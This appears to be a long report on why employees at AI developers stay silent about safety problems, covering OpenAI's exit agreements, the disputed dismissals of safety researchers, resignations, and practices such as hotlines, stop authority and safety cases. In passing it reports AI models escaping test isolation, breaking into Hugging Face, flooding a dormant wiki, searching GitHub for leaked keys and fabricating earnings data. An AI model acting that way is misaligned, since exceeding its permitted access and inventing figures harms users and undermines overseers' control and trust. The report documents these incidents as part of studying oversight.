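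Employees who expect no response may stay silent even where nobody would punish them. The British nuclear workers whom Siegl and colleagues surveyed were more confident that they could raise a concern safely than that anyone would act on it. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (2021), by Elad Sherf, Michael Parke and Sofya Isaakyan, combined the results of many earlier studies. It found that how often people speak up is more closely related to whether they expect to make a difference, while how often they hold something back is more closely related to whether they feel safe. An engineer can therefore speak up often and still keep quiet about a problem if raising it might damage her career.

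Others doubt their own evidence. James Detert and Amy Edmondson drew on 190 interviews at a large technology company for *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), and then tested what they had found with surveys of other workers. People followed unwritten rules about speaking to a boss:

- Don't criticise something the boss helped to create.
- Don't raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Don't go over the boss's head.
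- Don't embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Expect your career to suffer if you speak up.

Many employees took these rules for granted without having seen their current manager punish anyone. The rule about solid data is especially harmful near a deadline, because the missing data would often have come from a test that was cancelled or shortened.

Loyalty can silence employees who are neither afraid nor unsure. A tester may not want to make exhausted colleagues miss their launch. Employees at AI developers are often loyal to a mission as well as a team. Korbak and colleagues, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026, write that the company's mission had been central to their lives. Employees who believe their company is the most careful in a race may think any delay helps a less careful competitor.

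An engineer who weighed all this coolly would speak up when

*r* × *p* × *H* > *q* × *C* + *L*

Here *r* is the chance that the hazard is real, *p* is the chance that her warning changes the decision if the hazard is real, and *H* is how much she values preventing the harm. On the other side of the comparison, *q* is the chance that she is punished, *C* is how much the punishment would hurt her, and *L* is the damage she thinks speaking up would do to her team or its mission.

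Suppose she puts *r* at 0.5, *p* at 0.1, *H* at 100, *q* at 0.05, *C* at 200 and *L* at 2. The left side comes to 5 and the right side to 12, so she says nothing. A perfectly anonymous channel would reduce *q* to zero and the right side to 2, so she would speak. She would also speak if managers acted on three real warnings in ten instead of one, because the left side would rise to 15. But if they acted on only one in 50, the left side would fall to 1, and she would stay silent even with no risk of punishment.

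People rarely do this sum, and Detert and Edmondson's results suggest that they often go by habit. It still helps to explain why a remedy for one kind of silence can do nothing for another:

| Reason for silence | What would help | What would miss the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of punishment | A confidential channel, and visible protection for people who have used it | Training in how to spot hazards |
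| Belief that nothing will change | A reply to each report, with the decision and the reasons | A promise of anonymity |
| Doubt about the evidence | Permission to report a suspicion, and time for somebody to check it | A rule against retaliation |
| Loyalty to the team or mission | Leaders who treat finding a fault as part of the mission | A cash reward |

### Why better teams can report more errors

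As a doctoral student at Harvard, Edmondson expected better nursing teams to make fewer medication errors. For *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she compared eight units at two hospitals. Over six months, researchers counted errors from patients' charts and from what staff told them, and staff completed a survey about their teamwork and manager. Recorded error rates differed about tenfold between units and were higher in those with better teamwork and better-rated managers.

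She suspected that these teams were more willing to talk about mistakes. A research assistant who knew neither the error counts nor the survey results then observed the units and interviewed staff. His ranking of the units by how openly people discussed errors closely matched the ranking by recorded errors.

The number of errors on record depends on how many errors people make and how many of those come to light. If one unit makes 100 errors and reveals 60% of them, it has 60 on record. A unit that makes 150 and reveals 10% has only 15, so it looks four times safer even though it makes 50% more errors. The same could happen at an AI developer that compared its teams by the number of incidents they reported.

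Edmondson's explanation is persuasive, but eight units is a very small sample, and nobody knew how many errors each had really made. The more open units may have both made and revealed more mistakes. She then studied 51 teams at a manufacturer for *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), which gave psychological safety its current meaning in research. Teams that felt safer were more likely to ask for help, discuss errors and seek feedback. A review by Lance Frazier and colleagues, *Psychological Safety* (2017), pooled 136 samples with more than 22,000 people and found similar relationships across many kinds of work.

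Most of these studies measured feeling safe and speaking up at about the same time, so they cannot show which caused which. Feeling safe may lead people to speak, but it is just as possible that people speak, see their manager respond well, and then feel safe. A competent manager might also cause both, and when the same people answer every question, a good mood can raise all their scores. A developer could learn more by first introducing a change, such as a guaranteed reply to every report, in randomly chosen teams and comparing them with the rest. It would still have to check whether any extra reports were about real hazards.

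### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a release that included a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to say negative things about the company. The release also required them to keep its terms secret. Those who did not sign within 60 days could lose their vested equity, the part of their pay in equity that was already theirs. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the events at which they could sell their equity, so even those who kept it had a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

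Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement when he left in April 2024. His vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, according to a New York Times article republished by the NZ Herald. The news site Vox revealed the agreements in May. OpenAI then said that it had never taken back vested equity and never would. It also promised to drop the clause from its standard paperwork and release former employees from it. Altman said he was "genuinely embarrassed" not to have known about the agreements. Even if OpenAI never took anyone's equity, the threat of losing it may have kept former employees quiet.

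In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* counts eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind among the signatories. Only five of the eleven gave their names, and all five had left the company. Kokotajlo told the Times that current employees had signed anonymously because they feared retaliation.

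In the letter, which VentureBeat printed in full, the signatories asked AI companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to support open criticism, and to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. OpenAI replied that it valued rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline.

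The request to protect people who publish confidential information is the hardest to grant. An employee would have to judge when the other channels had failed, and might be wrong, or might reveal something that helps a competitor or a hacker. But if companies refuse altogether, each company alone decides whether it has handled a warning properly. An independent body that could receive confidential information without publishing it would address much of this objection, which may be why the signatories also asked for one.

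Platformer noted that the signatories gave few details in their letter and interviews. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint was that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. He said he had heard this from others, and Microsoft disputed it at the time. The signatories said confidentiality agreements kept them from saying more. That is plausible, because OpenAI had released people from their promise not to criticise it but still required them to keep its secrets. However, the signatories would have written much the same letter if they had no more details to give.

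### How many AI employees hold back

These cases cannot show how common silence is. A report commissioned by the US government came closer. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) quotes one of the report's writers as saying that the level of concern was "difficult to overstate". Gladstone AI, which produced the report, spoke to more than 200 people, including government officials and outside experts as well as employees of AI companies. The firm did not choose them at random, and worried employees had more reason than contented ones to talk. The Atlantic's interviews with OpenAI staff have the same limitation. Both sources are good evidence that some staff had serious worries, but neither shows what share did, or how many kept those worries from their managers.

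More is known about how many employees are willing to sign a statement. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, employees of several AI companies called for tools to deliberately slow down AI development. Korbak and colleagues write that 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, puts the total at more than 1,300. Others may have agreed but been afraid to sign. But signing took much less courage than objecting to a particular launch, because the signatories included Anthropic's co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist.

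An anonymous survey of 400 randomly chosen employees would give percentages accurate to within about five points, if they all replied. The most useful question would be a narrow one, such as whether the employee had kept a safety problem from a manager in the past year, and why. The people most afraid of being identified would be the least likely to answer, so an outside organisation would have to run the survey and keep the individual replies.

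### Disputed dismissals

After a company dismisses an employee who raised a warning, the public tends to confuse whether the employee was right about the hazard, whether they broke a company rule, and why the company dismissed them. The employee may have been right and also have broken a rule, and neither fact settles the reason for the dismissal. A dismissal soon after a complaint is weak evidence of retaliation when the employee's job is to find problems, because a safety engineer who complains every week will have complained in the week before any dismissal. A broken rule is also weak evidence for the employer's explanation if colleagues broke the same rule and kept their jobs.

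Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on safety at OpenAI. After a hacker broke into the company's internal messaging system, he wrote a memo to the board saying that OpenAI was not doing enough to keep foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) reports that the company denied dismissing him over the memo and, citing The Information, that it had accused him of leaking information to journalists.

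That June, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that human resources had reprimanded him over the memo, and that OpenAI later told him it was a reason for firing him rather than giving him a warning. He said the alleged leak was a document about safety preparations that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He had also declined to sign the 2023 staff letter demanding that the board resign after it removed Altman. The blogger thezvi cautions in *OpenAI #8* that this is only Aschenbrenner's side of the story.

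Nobody disputes that he wrote the memo and that OpenAI then dismissed him. By his own account, he also shared a company document with outsiders. It is unclear whether the document was confidential and how much the memo contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI dismissed a second researcher, Pavel Izmailov, at the same time, also for alleged leaks. The Decoder wrote that it was unknown what information the two men had allegedly leaked.

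**Robert Gruendel** led robot safety at Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoid robots. The company dismissed him in September 2025, and he sued that November. He says he warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also alleges that the company weakened a safety plan after he presented it to investors. He says Figure dismissed him days after his most thoroughly documented complaints and gave him a vague explanation about a change in business direction. Figure told reporters that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations were false.

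The two explanations for the dismissal don't match, which would count against Figure if Gruendel is reporting the conversation accurately. But so far only he has described it, and managers sometimes give a gentle reason to avoid an argument. Performance reviews from before the complaints would be good evidence of why Figure dismissed him. Impact tests could show whether the robots were dangerous, even if the dismissal was justified.

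OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in the autumn of 2026. On 1 October it told CBS News that they had handled sensitive information outside its procedures (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The Straits Times reported that all three had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks (*OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026). A week after OpenAI's statement, they published a letter to its safety committees, and each gave a separate explanation online.

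Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. He says OpenAI told him in a meeting, but never in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, quotes his reply: "Talking to METR was my job." According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while it was under way.

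Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says OpenAI objected that he talked too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denies leaking it. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing anything, kept his managers informed, and coordinated the work with board members and top executives.

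Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. The executive's messages then appeared in her inbox among her own. She says she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI has published less detail. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes its statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company gave NPR an internal memo for *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In the memo, a research leader wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns and strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations. The company also told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling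 went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

That last statement suggests that the work with the outside group was part of the case against them, which fits what Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI told them. It also suggests there were other violations, which they may not have mentioned or may not know about. The three deny making a widely discussed leak to The Information about whether OpenAI could still monitor its Astra model, and OpenAI has not publicly accused them of it.

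Wang's account would be the easiest to check, because IT departments normally keep records of requests and email systems record when someone opens a message. For Korbak and Balesni, investigators would need to know what the policy was at the time, what each man shared, and who had approved it. Without those records, it is reasonable to believe that OpenAI found some breach of its rules, but not to conclude that the breach was serious or that it was a pretext. Nothing published so far connects the dismissals with a launch date.

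The dismissals can silence other employees even if they were justified. Colleagues saw two people who had investigated the company's worst safety failure lose their jobs weeks later, and did not learn what the two had done. Wang wrote that the message to staff was to avoid raising concerns or working closely with outside groups. OpenAI may have good legal reasons not to publish details about individuals, but it can explain the rule without those details. The three asked it to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. If it did, employees who want to follow the rules would know what they are, and violations would be easier to recognise.

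### What a resignation achieves

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the usual terms for this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work. Exit can put pressure on an organisation that struggles to replace people, but those who care most about its quality may leave first, and they are often the ones who would have argued hardest for change. OpenAI's old agreements discouraged employees who left from explaining why.

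In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced online that he was leaving the AI industry after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers saw the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped.

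His resignation was costly, which makes it easier to believe he was sincere. He told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He still held equity in OpenAI, but that gave him a reason to keep quiet, because he was criticising OpenAI too.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was sincerely worried about what would happen next, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". That is a reasonable prediction about schedule pressure, but it includes no example of a skipped test or an accepted fault.

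Three colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that senior employees are generally the most concerned. Joe Benton, a safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

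Support from Hubinger and Marks made it much harder to dismiss Coxon as a newcomer who had misunderstood the company. They also kept their access to Anthropic's models and meetings, so unlike Coxon, they can object to the next decision. But their statements are a limited test of how freely Anthropic's staff can speak, because they did not contradict the company's leaders about the risk. The leaders had themselves warned of grave dangers from AI. It would take more courage to announce that Anthropic was about to release a particular model before its tests were complete.

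Employees who stay and object also risk being ignored. Hirschman gave the example of officials who doubted the Vietnam War. Their colleagues in the government came to expect their objections, listened politely and carried on. An AI company could likewise grow used to its safety researchers predicting disaster. It could also keep them too busy to press for large changes, as Robinson found at OpenAI.

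*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's when he left OpenAI in 2024 and about one million in two days for Sharma's when he left Anthropic. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the resignation with uniting three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate behind one bill. New York's city council then invited Coxon to a hearing alongside representatives of AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

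It is harder to say how much of this Coxon caused. Leike had made a similar complaint with far less effect, so the message alone cannot explain the response. Lichtenberg notes that Americans had turned against data centres in early 2026, which made them more receptive to criticism of AI companies. He also describes an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. This can happen with true or false warnings, so the number of views is not evidence that Coxon was right. The Hugging Face breach had also alarmed politicians before Coxon resigned, and NPR reports that it contributed to his decision.

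It is also hard to tell whether Coxon's post led to changes at the companies. On 12 September, days after the post, Altman promised to give independent evaluators continuing access to OpenAI, similar to an employee's. NPR describes this as a response to safety concerns and says OpenAI was following Anthropic. Coxon may have hastened the promise, but OpenAI had other reasons to make it.

Hirschman also recognised that leaving does not protect people from harm that affects everyone. A customer who dislikes a restaurant can eat elsewhere, but Coxon will live with whatever Anthropic and OpenAI build, so resigning makes sense mainly if it lets him say or do something he couldn't as an employee. Hubinger's statement suggests that Coxon could have described the general danger without leaving, though perhaps to fewer people.

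Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI drew less attention but had a clearer result. He refused to sign a document, journalists obtained its terms, and within weeks the company agreed to change them. He had earlier told Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety". He says that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed.

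## Internal practices that get a warning investigated

Kokotajlo got OpenAI to change its exit agreements by leaving, but an engineer who finds a fault two days before a launch needs a faster way to get it investigated without losing her job. Airlines, carmakers, NASA and the US nuclear regulator have developed practices for this, and developers of AI and self-driving cars have started to copy some of them.

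Each practice improves only part of the process from raising a warning to acting on it. An anonymous hotline, for example, makes it easier to raise a problem but won't stop a manager who hears about the problem from launching anyway.

### How strong the evidence is

The best evidence comes from experiments with supervisors, who evidently change their priorities when their own managers pay attention to those priorities. For *Modifying Supervisory Practices to Improve Subunit Safety* (2002), the psychologist Dov Zohar interviewed workers at a maintenance centre about recent conversations with their supervisors. Some supervisors then received weekly feedback on how often they had discussed safety, which showed how they ranked it against speed and schedules. Their managers saw the same figures. Minor injuries fell in these supervisors' groups, and more workers wore earplugs. In 2014 Zohar and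 Tal Polachek published a randomised study at a manufacturing company, where feedback on how supervisors talked to workers also improved safety.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, cover far more workplaces but show causes less clearly. *Workplace Safety* (2009), by Michael Christian and colleagues, found fewer accidents in groups with a better safety climate. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), by Jeremy Beus and colleagues, found that injuries predicted climate better than climate predicted injuries. Part of the link probably comes from injuries affecting climate, because people think less of their employer's safety after a colleague gets hurt. Belief in management's commitment to safety predicted injuries more reliably than any other attitude the surveys measured.

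In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied reports to American companies' internal hotlines and found that companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller government fines. A busy hotline is therefore not a sign of a bad company. The reports themselves may not have reduced the lawsuits, however, since well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons.

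The evidence for most individual practices consists of single cases, because a programme like the shuttle's can't be repeated with and without an independent engineering authority to compare the results. The experiments counted minor injuries at ordinary workplaces, so their results may not apply to rare software failures.

### A named owner and a written answer

A tracked report has a number, one person responsible for it, and a date by which that person must write down what they decided and why. Tracking makes a warning harder to lose between teams and ensures that whoever gave it gets an answer. If OpenAI staff had filed such a report about the message board they noticed in May 2026, the leaders who restarted the hacking tests in July could have found it and known whom to ask. Mowshowitz writes that the team decided not to tell its superiors, a claim that goes further than OpenAI's own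 account. He lists a centralised process for responding to incidents among the reforms in OpenAI's plan.

The evidence for requiring managers to answer warnings in writing is indirect. Research on employee silence suggests that people speak up more when they expect to make a difference, but the research did not test such a rule.

OpenAI handles reports of misconduct and reports about AI safety differently, according to its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). The company aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest, assigns the report to a team, and normally updates the reporter within 30 days. If a report is about AI safety, such as a gap in testing or a weak safeguard, the compliance team reviews it with experts and tells the reporter when the review is finished. The policy sets no deadline for this review, which it describes as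 "not considered a formal investigation".

The review is meant to establish whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It could help when a warning failed to reach them, but it is much less useful when they override one, because a director who read the test results and launched anyway would pass the review. An employee who thinks a colleague intentionally broke a safety policy can report that as misconduct and ask for an investigation, but most overrides break no policy.

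Deadlines for answers can also fail, because a manager with 30 overdue reports can write "reviewed, no action needed" on all of them in an afternoon. A better rule would require each answer to name the evidence the manager considered and what would change the decision.

### Sorting 200 concerns

Someone has to decide which concerns deserve a full investigation. In a hypothetical example, a developer's staff raise 200 concerns a year, of which four are serious. A full investigation takes 40 hours and always reaches the right answer. Investigating all 200 would take 8,000 hours, so the company starts with a two-hour check of each. The check flags 90% of the serious concerns and, by mistake, 15% of the other 196.

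The checks take 400 hours a year. In an average year they flag 3.6 serious concerns and 29.4 harmless ones, and investigating those 33 takes another 1,320 hours. The total of 1,720 hours is about one person's working year. The company misses an average of two serious concerns every five years. About one investigation in nine finds anything serious, so the investigators will seem to be wasting most of their time even though the system is working well.

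Now the company halves the time for each check to one hour. People who can no longer be sure about a concern have to do something with it, and the result depends on whether they pass doubtful cases on or close them:

| | Two-hour check | One hour, doubtful cases passed on | One hour, doubtful cases closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious concerns flagged | 90% | 85% | 60% |
| Other concerns flagged | 15% | 30% | 5% |
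| Full investigations a year | 33 | 62 | 12 |
| Total hours a year | 1,720 | 2,688 | 688 |
| Serious concerns missed a year | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

If the people doing the shorter check pass doubtful cases on, the check takes more of the company's time than it saves, because every false alarm takes 40 hours. If they close those cases, the workload falls by 60%, but they miss four times as many serious concerns. Managers will see the saving immediately, but they won't see the missed concerns until one causes harm. A team with a launch approaching and no spare investigators is likely to close doubtful cases, even if nobody has decided to accept more risk.

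Letting people appeal would catch some of the serious concerns that the company wrongly closed. Suppose half of the people who raised those concerns ask for a full investigation, along with a tenth of everyone else whose concern was closed. In the last column, these appeals add about 780 hours and halve the number of serious concerns missed to 0.8. Appeals help because the people who raised the concerns often know more about them than someone who spent an hour reading.

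### Near misses and protection from punishment

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. The crew reported it and United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA took over the scheme the next year and still runs it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and mechanics use it to report their mistakes and near misses. NASA's analysts can phone the person who filed a report with questions before they remove the name from the file. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other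 way, it normally imposes no fine or suspension on someone who reported it to NASA within ten days. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

The system helps people raise warnings and passes them on to other companies. It has received more than two million reports, so the protection evidently encourages people to use it. Its effect on accidents is much harder to measure, partly because regulators also required airliners to carry devices that warn of approaching ground. NASA can alert the FAA and the airlines to a hazard but cannot make anyone fix it.

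AI developers could use something similar. If the first company whose models escaped a test had been able to tell the others in confidence, some might have checked their own test environments sooner.

Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that OpenAI has a process for publishing cases of models misbehaving, which any employee may flag. The company aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases take longer. Employees who want an incident disclosed but are overruled can take the matter to senior leaders. OpenAI published six cases when it announced the process in September 2026. In one, a model searched the code-sharing site GitHub for leaked access keys, and made up earnings data when it couldn't find the real figures.

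That is good evidence that OpenAI uses the process, but the oldest of the six cases was from the previous October. OpenAI also acted under outside pressure. Researchers had just found about 17,000 posts by its agents on a long-dormant German wiki, and the company admitted it had never disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

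#### Anonymity or follow-up

Anonymity is the surest protection for someone who fears retaliation, and the only one that does not depend on trusting managers. But an anonymous note about a strange test result may be useless if nobody can ask which version of the model produced it. A company will also find it hard to protect or thank someone it cannot identify. Anonymity can also fail in a small team, because if six people ran a test, a report about it must have come from one of them.

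NASA's arrangement is confidential but not anonymous. Its analysts briefly know the reporter's name but don't disclose it to the regulator or the employer. OpenAI's hotline lets the compliance team exchange messages with a reporter who stays anonymous, and the company says it cannot trace the sender from the hotline's technical data. Either method is better for a technical warning than a one-way anonymous note, because investigators can often tell whether the warning is serious by asking a few follow-up questions. NASA's method has the further advantage that the person asking them doesn't work for the company.

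### Authority to stop the work

A worker on a Toyota assembly line who sees a problem pulls a cord. A team leader comes over, and unless they solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that section, the line stops. Stop authority of this kind reverses the usual default, in which work continues until somebody persuades a manager to stop it.

General Motors closed its plant in Fremont, California, in 1982, after years of poor quality and bad labour relations. Toyota and General Motors reopened it together two years later and hired mostly people who had worked there before. Paul Adler reported in *Time-and-Motion Regained* (1993) that by the end of 1986 the plant was more productive than any other General Motors plant, and its quality was excellent. The improvement can't have come mainly from different workers. But Toyota also brought new managers, training and a promise to avoid layoffs,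 so the cord that let workers stop the line explains only part of the improvement.

A test operator in a self-driving car can take over at any moment, but that stops only one car. Robbie Miller wanted junior staff at Uber to be able to stop testing altogether. Stop authority fails when people formally have it but expect trouble for using it. If a fleet's 200 operators go a year without stopping testing, managers should find out why before treating it as a good sign. They can also run drills in which an operator stops a test over a harmless planted fault, and see how the supervisor reacts.

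AI developers need the technical means to stop a job as well as the authority to do so. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a system that tracks its research jobs and can halt a model's output. OpenAI's *Control Room* says this happens "within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene", which excludes the time taken to decide. The system also halts the output if the system itself fails. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on OpenAI's new safeguards, gives the timeline of an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and the job stopped two and a half hours after that.

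Thirty-five seconds is very short compared with two and a half hours, so most of the delay in a case like that comes from people deciding what to do. A faster switch would also not have helped on 27 June, when OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Automatic stops could help more. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI now stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The company has already decided that this event is serious enough to stop a job, so staff don't have to argue about it at night with a training run at stake.

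### Reviewers who don't answer for the schedule

After the loss of Columbia, investigators proposed an independent engineering authority, in which engineers outside the shuttle programme would own the technical requirements and approve every exception to them. NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. They report outside the programme they review, and disagreements can go up to the agency's administrator. The aim is to get warnings to someone who can overrule a programme manager who needs to launch.

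The arrangement was tested in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching Discovery because foam might still come off parts of the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. He argued that the crew could wait on the space station for rescue if foam damaged the shuttle. He also thought that a delay could force NASA to rush later flights before the shuttle retired. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections but did not appeal, because they accepted that the crew could shelter on the station.

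Discovery's safe return doesn't prove Griffin right, just as 24 safe flights proved little before Challenger. He overrode a warning, partly because of the schedule. But unlike Moore and Aldrich in 1986, he knew of the objection and answered it, and everyone could see who had accepted the risk and why. An independent authority can achieve this even when it is overruled.

#### Formal dissent

Employees of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission who think the agency has made a technical mistake can submit a differing professional opinion in writing. A small panel, with one member chosen from the employee's nominees, studies it and reports to a senior manager, who decides. The employee can appeal. This procedure gives someone without rank a way to reopen a decision and get a reasoned answer.

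Michael Peck, an inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's formal dissent procedure in 2013 to argue that newly studied earthquake faults meant the plant no longer met the terms of its licence. The agency rejected his view in 2014 and turned down his appeal, and the plant kept running throughout. The procedure's main weakness for a company with a launch date is that it can take a year. An AI developer would need a version that takes days, and a rule on whether the launch waits for the result. Dissent can also become a ritual in which the review panel is polite and thorough but never agrees with the employee. A company can watch for this by counting how often dissent changes a decision.

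#### Veto or advice

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. At most AI developers, it isn't clear who has the final say. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examined the published safety documents of 12 companies and found that they generally leave open who could veto a decision.

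Nobody can trade a veto against revenue. Someone with a veto also has to object only once, whereas people soon ignore an adviser who objects to every launch. But people with a veto get blamed for accidents and get no credit for useful products, so they may block too much, and leaders may respond by appointing someone agreeable. A veto can also lead everyone else to stop worrying about safety because they see it as another person's job.

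A veto works best for conditions that the company can define in advance and check, such as whether a model escapes its isolated environment during a test. Advice is better for questions of judgment, such as whether testers' unease about a model that flatters users outweighs good user data. An executive would still be free to reject the advice, as Griffin was, but should have to do so in writing and tell the board before the launch.

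Campos and colleagues propose a similar division of work for AI developers. One person owns each risk, the board oversees senior managers' decisions, and an independent audit function can challenge them. Few companies had adopted this when their safety documents were scored. Seven of the 12 companies got 0% for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also 0%. Only Anthropic, which scored 75%, described such an executive role in detail.

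### OpenAI's Preparedness team

Until the summer of 2026, a single team at OpenAI assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had disbanded this team at the end of July, days after disclosing that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) says the team's work went to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

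The two sides disagree more about the word "disbanded" than about who does which work. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team for about five months, stayed at OpenAI to work on AI that improves itself.

The main argument for keeping one team is independence, because people who don't build a model have less reason to hope it passes. A single team can also notice when a cyber result and an alignment result point to the same danger. OpenAI had just suffered a breach partly because different groups each had only part of the relevant information. If something goes wrong, everyone also knows whose assessment to read. The Next Web reports that OpenAI had already dissolved two other safety teams, superalignment and AGI readiness.

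The argument for splitting safety work among engineering teams is that specialists who work beside the engineers learn of problems earlier and understand them better. A biologist who attends the weekly meetings will hear that a new model has become good at planning experiments long before a central office receives the finished evaluation. People can also send their concerns to a central team and then forget them. Airlines and nuclear plants face the same choice, and many keep on-site safety staff who report to someone elsewhere.

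OpenAI may have ended up with something like that, since the specialists report to Jain. The arrangement will probably work if she can delay a launch and her superiors don't judge her by launch dates. After the change, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September. A split team can evidently still stop a model, although two decisions are a short record.

Some responsibilities at OpenAI are unclear. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written before the change, names the head of Preparedness as one of the people who may propose new rules. OpenAI could remove much of the doubt by saying who now holds that power, and who signs the overall judgment when each specialist finds a model acceptable but their findings together suggest it is dangerous.

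### Safety cases and release gates

Release gates and safety cases put the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. On the night before Challenger's launch, engineers had to prove that the seals would fail. A safety case would have required NASA's contractor to show that the seals would hold at 26°F, and it lacked the flight or test evidence to do so.

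A safety case can delay a launch. Aurora, the company that bought Uber's self-driving unit, planned to start running trucks without drivers in Texas by the end of 2024. In October 2024 it postponed the launch to April 2025 to allow more time for validation. That April it declared its safety case for the Dallas–Houston route complete and then launched. A few weeks later it put observers back in the driver's seat because the truck's manufacturer asked for them, though Aurora said they weren't necessary. The delay shows that Aurora took the process seriously, but it doesn't show that the safety case was correct, because Aurora wrote the case itself.

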